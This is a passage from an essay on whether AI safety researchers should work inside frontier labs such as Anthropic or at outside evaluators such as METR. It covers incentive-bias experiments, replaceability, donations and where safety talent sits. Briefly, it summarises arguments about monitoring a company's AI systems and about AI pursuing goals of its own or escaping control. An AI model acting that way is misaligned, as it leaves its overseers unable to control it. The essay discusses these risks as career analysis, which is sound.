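Two Anthropic employees used that platform after Coxon resigned. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, publicly put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Hubinger added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that companies keep building AI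 partly because of commercial pressure.

These are surprisingly blunt statements from people with jobs to lose, and they count against the idea that lab staff must keep quiet. They are weaker evidence about junior staff and applicants, who have less standing. Staff may also find it easier to call the whole industry dangerous than to criticise a particular decision by their manager.

Carlsmith negotiated his freedom to write before he joined Anthropic. The company must approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can write about other subjects, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He keeps the communications staff informally updated about what he plans to write about AI. He acknowledged that social pressure could still restrain him, and said he would treat being unable to write as he wanted as a strong reason to leave.

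### Should other people criticise the choice?

Friends might notice biases that people miss in themselves. In *Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023), however, a forum user called Eevee argued that effective altruists should not scrutinise an individual's career choice unless that person wants feedback, though criticising organisations is fine. Eevee had overheard someone at a party joke that a friend at a large AI safety organisation was selling out. Eevee wrote that outsiders rarely know why a person took a job, and that people respond badly to advice they didn't ask for.

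Many readers thought Eevee was defending capabilities work, and Eevee edited the post to say it was about safety staff. Most replies still disagreed. Oliver Habryka said that people have most of their impact through their careers, so career choice should affect their standing in the community. He also worried about commercial work with a safety label, as Raemon later did.

A commenter called levin wanted critics to speak up politely and listen to the answer. A good answer is evidence that someone is acting in good faith, and critics who stay silent never get that evidence. Larks expected that safety-minded people at labs would often do good, but compared staying silent about a truly harmful job to letting a friend drive drunk. Another commenter, harfe, thought extra scrutiny was fair when the pay was extraordinarily high.

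The critics are right about this, as long as they ask about the decision and don't start by accusing someone of greed. Public contempt could bias people against labs instead.

### Why resignations don't reveal how common bias is

Coxon and Kokotajlo gave up money, or were prepared to, but that does not show that people who stay care about it more. People who leave for reasons of conscience are unusual, which is why newspapers write about them. Those who stay include people who are rationalising and people who correctly think they have found the best job for them, and both will say that they believe in the work.

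Suppose a lab has 100 safety staff and five resign in protest. Whether 10 or 60 of the other 95 would leave if they could get equal pay and status elsewhere, an outsider would see the same five resignations. The outsider also wouldn't see the people who turned down an offer and never mentioned it.

### Experiments on incentives and judgement

Experiments can avoid this problem by giving people a stake at random. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), by the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein, describes a series of studies based on a real Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist hit by a car sued the driver for $100,000. The researchers assigned each student to one side, gave both sides the same case materials and asked them to predict what a judge had awarded. Students earned a bonus for an accurate guess, so they had a reason to be honest with themselves.

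When students knew their side before reading the materials, those on the motorcyclist's side expected about $18,600 more on average than those on the other side. When they learned their side only after reading, the gap was about $6,900. The pairs then negotiated over small sums of real money, and failed to settle 28% of the time in the first condition and 6% in the second. The stake seems to have affected the students mainly by changing how they read the evidence.

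Professionals' judgement can also shift in favour of whoever hires them. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes an experiment in which 139 auditors at a large firm judged ambiguous accounting cases. Some were told to imagine that the company under audit had hired them, and others that a different company had. The first group was on average 30% more likely to find that the accounts followed the rules, though no real client was paying them.

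Pay can also change who takes a job without changing anyone's mind. Using surveys, laboratory experiments and labour-market data, Florian Schneider, Fanny Brun and Roberto Weber found in *Sorting and Wage Premiums in Immoral Work* (2020) that work people considered immoral paid more, and that those who minded acting immorally the least were the most likely to do it in the experiments. If AI labs are similar, high pay could fill them with less worried people even if every employee reasoned perfectly. But safety researchers often take lab jobs because they are worried, and Marks wrote that concern rises with seniority.

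None of these participants was choosing a career. The students had a few dollars at stake and the auditors had nothing, while Hannah could have hundreds of thousands. Larger stakes might bias her more, or might make her think harder. She also cares about the answer, while the students had little reason to. On the other hand, her evidence is much more ambiguous than a file about a traffic accident, and no judge will ever tell her the right answer. The experiments make some distortion likely, but they can't be used to estimate its size at Anthropic.

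A direct study would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could ask people to rate the impact of several jobs before they applied and again after offers arrived. If people with lab offers raised their ratings of labs more than people with METR offers raised their ratings of METR, pay or status might be the reason. The researchers would still have to separate the effect of pay and status from the effect of what each group learned in interviews.

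### What a person can do about it

Babcock and Loewenstein's work also suggests that people might reduce this bias by listing the weaknesses of their own case. Telling students about the bias did not make their own predictions less biased, but asking students in another experiment to list the weaknesses of their side's case cut the gap between the two sides' predictions from about $21,800 to about $4,700. Carlsmith similarly published the objections to his decision, but only after he had made it.

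Students who read the file before they had a side were much less biased, so Hannah should compare METR with Anthropic in writing before either of them makes an offer. A commenter on Elmore's argument suggested further precautions for people who do join a lab, such as living well below their salary, keeping friends outside the company, and publicly naming conditions under which they would reconsider or quit. The conditions need to be specific. Carlsmith thought a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race, but he did not say in his post how he would recognise it.

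## Is safety work outside the labs worth more?

Safety work outside the labs is sometimes worth more, but nobody has shown that it usually is. The question matters because biased career advice does harm only when it sends people to the wrong job. The case for working outside is strongest for experienced researchers with an offer from Anthropic, which already employs many safety researchers, and weakest for beginners, because outside organisations have few people to supervise them.

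### Comparing two jobs

The value of Hannah taking a lab job is how much more good she would do in it than the next hire. Her work and donations count in the job's favor, and any acceleration of AI counts against it because it leaves less time to make AI safe. If the next hire would have donated just as much, or sped up AI just as much, that factor makes no difference.

The same formula works for METR, where she would have no equity to give away and would probably speed up AI much less. With invented numbers, the two jobs might come out like this:

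Anthropic: 10 − 8 − 1 + 2 = 3

METR: 6 − 4 = 2

Hannah's total is slightly higher at Anthropic. But if METR's post would otherwise stay empty, there is no one else's work to subtract from her total there, and it is 6 at METR against 3 at Anthropic.

When the gap is one unit, an error of more than one unit in any input can reverse the ranking. METR would rank higher if Anthropic's next hire would have done 9.5 units of good, if Hannah added 2.5 units of acceleration, or if she never donated. If the METR post would otherwise stay empty, Anthropic would need a much larger correction to rank higher, such as a next hire who could do only 4 units of good.

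Hannah's choice also affects where the candidate she displaces works. Suppose Tom is the runner-up for both jobs. Either Hannah does 10 units at Anthropic and Tom does 4 at METR, or Tom does 8 at Anthropic and Hannah does 6 at METR. Both arrangements total 14 units, so they differ only in acceleration and donations. If Tom would otherwise leave AI safety altogether, it matters much more which job Hannah leaves open for him.

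### Work that only labs can do

MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It found that labs treat safety research and implementation as separate jobs: researchers test new ideas, and engineers build them into products. An implementation engineer might have to make a model less likely to produce harmful answers without making it worse at coding or following instructions. According to MATS, nobody can study this work outside a frontier lab. Labs mostly fill these jobs with engineers they already employ, so Hannah might have to join in another role first.

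This is a good reply to people who think outsiders can do the research and leave labs to adopt it, because someone inside a lab has to make the research work in the product.

Holden Karnofsky, by then working at Anthropic, told Wiblin in July 2025 that a frontier company can also influence its competitors. It can develop safety measures cheap enough for them to copy, and it can attract recruits by being responsible, which puts pressure on rivals to improve. It can also use its own models to gather evidence of danger. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Anthropic's 2023 "responsible scaling policy", a framework for managing the risks of more powerful models, which seems to have led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to create similar ones within a year. One forum commenter, however, thought that work on such commitments hadn't succeeded.

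Karnofsky also argued that if everyone worried about AI stayed away from the labs, progress would slow only slightly, because less worried people would get the investment and much of the talent. He would like AI to move more slowly, but thought this withdrawal would be bad on balance. He has a large financial stake in this through his wife, Anthropic's president. His argument is also about what the whole group should do, and Hannah is deciding about only one job. Losing all the safety-minded people at labs could make the world much worse, even if the next person to join them would do more good at METR. Karnofsky himself said that outside groups could have just as much impact.

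In *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris (2025) of the nonprofit Redwood Research argued that a few insiders could substantially reduce risk even at a reckless company. He imagined one where only ten employees take seriously the danger that AI systems will pursue goals of their own. They have little influence, and the company tolerates them only while that is easier than firing them, so their safety measures have to be cheap, use little computing power and cause colleagues little trouble. He thought they could still reduce the risk by gathering evidence of danger, monitoring the company's AI systems and doing alignment research.

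Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that almost every useful measure disrupts other people's work. He also doubted that ten safety researchers picked at random would achieve much. If the company had 1,000 researchers, the ten might expect 1% of its computing power. Shlegeris had suggested 3%, and Shah guessed 0.3%, though he thought they could do useful safety work even with that.

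Shlegeris's argument favours labs with very few safety staff. He said it didn't apply to Anthropic, where many people would already try to implement reasonable safety techniques, so one more would add far less. He thought Anthropic might still be a good place to do research that other companies could use.

### Acceleration and weak influence

Safety research can also speed up AI development, since safer models are often better products. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, helped researchers control models and arguably sped up the whole field. 80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk on balance, but acknowledges that people disagree strongly about which research does so.

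Slower progress might not always be safer. If companies delayed advances in AI while the world's supply of chips kept growing, later progress could be more sudden, leaving less time to study systems that were nearly dangerous. This could make acceleration less harmful, or even beneficial in some cases, but someone with a lab offer would have a personal motive to believe it.

A critic on LessWrong always tells software engineers not to work at a frontier lab. In the critic's view, most safety work at labs gives them an excuse to keep building more powerful models without solving the hard problems. To change a lab's course, a recruit would have to:

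- reach a position of influence
- keep her own judgement while she got there
- push the company against its financial incentives
- survive the backlash.

The critic was almost as doubtful about recruits who hope to blow the whistle. Labs may show their most sensitive information only to senior staff, and a whistleblower usually gets one chance.

Newcomers have a harder time influencing a lab as it grows. Anthropic had around 3,000 employees in May 2026, up from roughly 300 in December 2023, according to Palazzolo's organisation chart *Anthropic*, published by The Information. A brilliant recruit could still have more influence than the average employee, but she now has many more colleagues to persuade.

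Someone replied to the critic that if labs had even a 20% chance of building an aligned superintelligence, raising it to 20.01% would be an incredible achievement for one person. This is true, because if failure would kill all eight billion people alive, that increase would save 800,000 lives on average. But the same reasoning applies to METR, where Hannah might raise the odds by more, so it is a reason to work on AI safety, but not a reason to prefer a lab.

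Another commenter asked what the extra 0.01 points might cost. Suppose labs have a 20% chance of solving alignment and nonprofits would have an 80% chance if they had enough time. If either success would be enough and the two chances are independent, the chance that both fail is

0.8 × 0.2 = 16%.

Raising the labs' chance by 0.01 points lowers the chance of failure by 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 points. If the same work speeds up AI and lowers the nonprofits' chance by 0.0025 points, the chance of failure rises by 0.0025 × 0.8 = 0.002 points, which cancels the gain.

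The result depends heavily on that 80%, which seems very generous to nonprofits. If their chance were only 20%, the work could set them back four times as much before it did net harm. Treating the chances as independent is also odd, since a lab would have to adopt whatever the nonprofits discovered. But the calculation shows what the two sides would need to estimate. The person who proposed the 20% figure thought that one alignment researcher's contribution to safety would far outweigh any speedup, and that only unrealistic numbers would give a different result.

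### From Anthropic to METR

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he argued that competition makes every frontier company invest too little in safety. He thought that simply holding AI progress at its current pace could be a win, but he doubted that governments would find the will to restrain companies while outsiders could not see what was happening at the frontier. In his view, a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. At METR, he hoped to help show that independent checks are possible.

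This is a strong argument for outside work because it doesn't depend on how good Anthropic's staff are. However honest Hannah is, she can't provide an independent check on her own employer. But METR depends on labs for access, and Anthropic can redact METR's findings, as it did in 2026. More staff at METR wouldn't fix either problem, though more public pressure might.

Benton's move also shows that people can work at a lab and later outside one. He presumably learned things at Anthropic that will help him at METR, which is a reason to work at a lab first. But 80,000 Hours warns that governments and independent evaluators may be wary of former lab employees, especially those who still own shares.

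Lab researchers aren't completely free to share what they learn, either. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* quoted a former OpenAI employee who described how policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers before publication. Researchers avoided some projects because they expected the company to block the results. Transformer also reported that some lab employees have little more access to models than academics do, so Hannah should ask what access her team would have.

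### Would someone else do the job anyway?

80,000 Hours considers "someone else would do it anyway" a weak excuse for doing harm, though people often use it to defend taking lab jobs. A company that offers someone a job probably expects them to do it better than the next candidate, so if the work is harmful, they would do more harm. Hiring more people also lets the company get more done. And most people think it is wrong to do something harmful even if someone else would have done it.

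Replaceability also applies to good work. If Hannah says her contribution to acceleration hardly matters because a runner-up would have made it, she must subtract the safety research the runner-up would have done from her own. The common claim that a safety-minded person should take a lab job instead of someone careless works only if the next candidate is careless. For a job on an alignment team, the next candidate may well be another worried effective altruist.

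The number of applicants suggests that labs have plenty of people to choose from. Transformer reported that applications to MATS had risen roughly twentyfold in three years. When MATS followed up scholars who had continued their research after its spring 2024 programme, most had been aiming for a frontier lab, but by that December it found no clear case of one who had planned to join a lab and done so. Labs have grown a great deal since then, so this is weak evidence about hiring now. A large pool of applicants can also include very few people who can do the job.

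A lot depends on how the lab sets its hiring targets. If Anthropic has one vacancy on a team, Hannah displaces someone by taking it, but if it hires everyone above a certain standard, she displaces nobody and the full value of her work counts. The MATS interviews found that some large organisations had room for more staff but couldn't grow because of internal headcount limits. 80,000 Hours thinks replaceability is usually too hard to model to matter much. That may be too dismissive when Hannah can ask both employers what they would do if she said no.

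### Where safety researchers already work

One forum commenter estimated that about 55% of effective altruism's AI safety talent works at Anthropic. The commenter had kept private spreadsheets of organisations and their full-time safety staff for several years, and weighted people by talent. A plain headcount gave Anthropic a larger share, but the commenter thought this was an overcount. Another participant doubted the 55% figure, especially if it was meant to include people in non-technical work. The thread appears to date from late 2025 or later, since one comment uses Open Philanthropy's new name.

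The 55% estimate is one person's judgement of who counts and how talented they are, and it covers only effective altruists, so it shouldn't be used as a figure for the whole AI safety field. Another count put the number of full-time safety staff at four labs at about 373, about 200 of them at OpenAI. If Anthropic was one of the four, it had fewer safety staff than OpenAI. Both counts could be right, because many of OpenAI's safety staff may not be effective altruists.

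Beth Barnes, who runs METR, gave more concrete evidence that experienced researchers have gathered at Anthropic. From memory, she named about 30 people there who had previously worked on safety at other labs, nonprofits or universities. She thought only two or three of METR's staff had been doing full-time technical safety work before they joined. Another commenter said this count was too narrow and named more than a dozen METR staff who had been involved in the field for years. Barnes has an interest in showing that METR doesn't draw talent away from other organizations, but the contrast with Anthropic is large even on the broader count.

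The training programme MATS reported that about 80% of its 446 alumni worked directly in AI safety or security, and that around 10% had co-founded organisations, including Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. These figures don't separate safety jobs at labs from those elsewhere.

A different analyst looked at more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS, and estimated that about 4.5% worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. The analyst worked quickly and considered such figures only a rough guide. In an earlier MATS survey, three alumni described their work as capabilities work. Two of them worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. So some people who train for safety work end up making models more powerful, but apparently not many.

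The concentration of safety researchers at Anthropic could lower the value of one more hire there, because the team has probably already started its most promising projects and the next-best candidate for any job is probably very good. It also leaves fewer people to check the company from outside or advise governments. But researchers who work near many others can learn from them and share tools, so the twentieth member of a strong team may achieve more than she would alone. The need for independent checks gives METR an advantage over Anthropic, though nobody has measured how large that advantage is.

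### Can outside organisations take more people?

METR's unfilled jobs suggest that outside organisations need people. But Barnes, the job board's manager, has pointed out that a cause can need more people even when its organisations have too few managers to take them on. Applicants with excellent credentials may also lack the specific skills or knowledge a job requires.

One person replied that if this is true, telling people the world needs them to work on AI is misleading, since there don't seem to be enough jobs for half the good candidates. Another compared this recruiting to advertising tacos all over the city and running out of ingredients after 50 customers.

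The MATS interviews support Barnes. Many talented juniors were entering the field, but technical organisations had too few senior researchers to supervise them. The organisations therefore hired people who needed little supervision, even when they had the money to hire more people. For a beginner with no outside offer, the value of outside work in the formula may be zero, so a lab that would train her could easily be the better choice.

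For senior researchers, the same shortage makes work outside the labs more valuable. If Hannah could supervise three juniors whom METR would otherwise turn away, their work would count toward the value of her job there. She could do some supervision from a lab, since MATS draws mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as nonprofits, but she couldn't give outside juniors permanent jobs. Her offer from METR also suggests that it has room for her, which is more useful to know than whether the field is short of people.

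### What pay and donations are worth

80,000 Hours takes high salaries and rapid hiring as signs that labs are short of talent. These are good evidence that Hannah would be valuable to Anthropic, but weak evidence of her value to safety. A lab may pay a safety researcher well because her work improves its products, or because a competitor would pay as much for her to do capabilities work. If so, high pay could even be a warning sign that the job speeds up AI. Transformer reported that an average computer science PhD stipend is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff, but this doesn't mean that a student's safety research does a fifth as much good.

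Donations are a better argument for lab pay. In the discussion of Carlsmith's move, an Anthropic employee who had helped colleagues plan their giving said those colleagues had already arranged some very substantial donations, most of them still confidential. Hannah's hypothetical shares would yield $400,000 for charity under the later matching terms, enough to pay one METR researcher for about a year. But for all of those shares to vest, she would have to work at Anthropic for four years, which she could have spent working at METR.

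The gift would also do little for METR if METR can raise money but can't find researchers. It would do much more for a small policy group that had found a good candidate but couldn't afford the salary. Even then, many of Hannah's newly rich colleagues would be giving at the same time, and each extra dollar will probably do less good once the best projects are funded. If critics are right that AI safety lacks people and not money, her donations can do less to make up for her absence.
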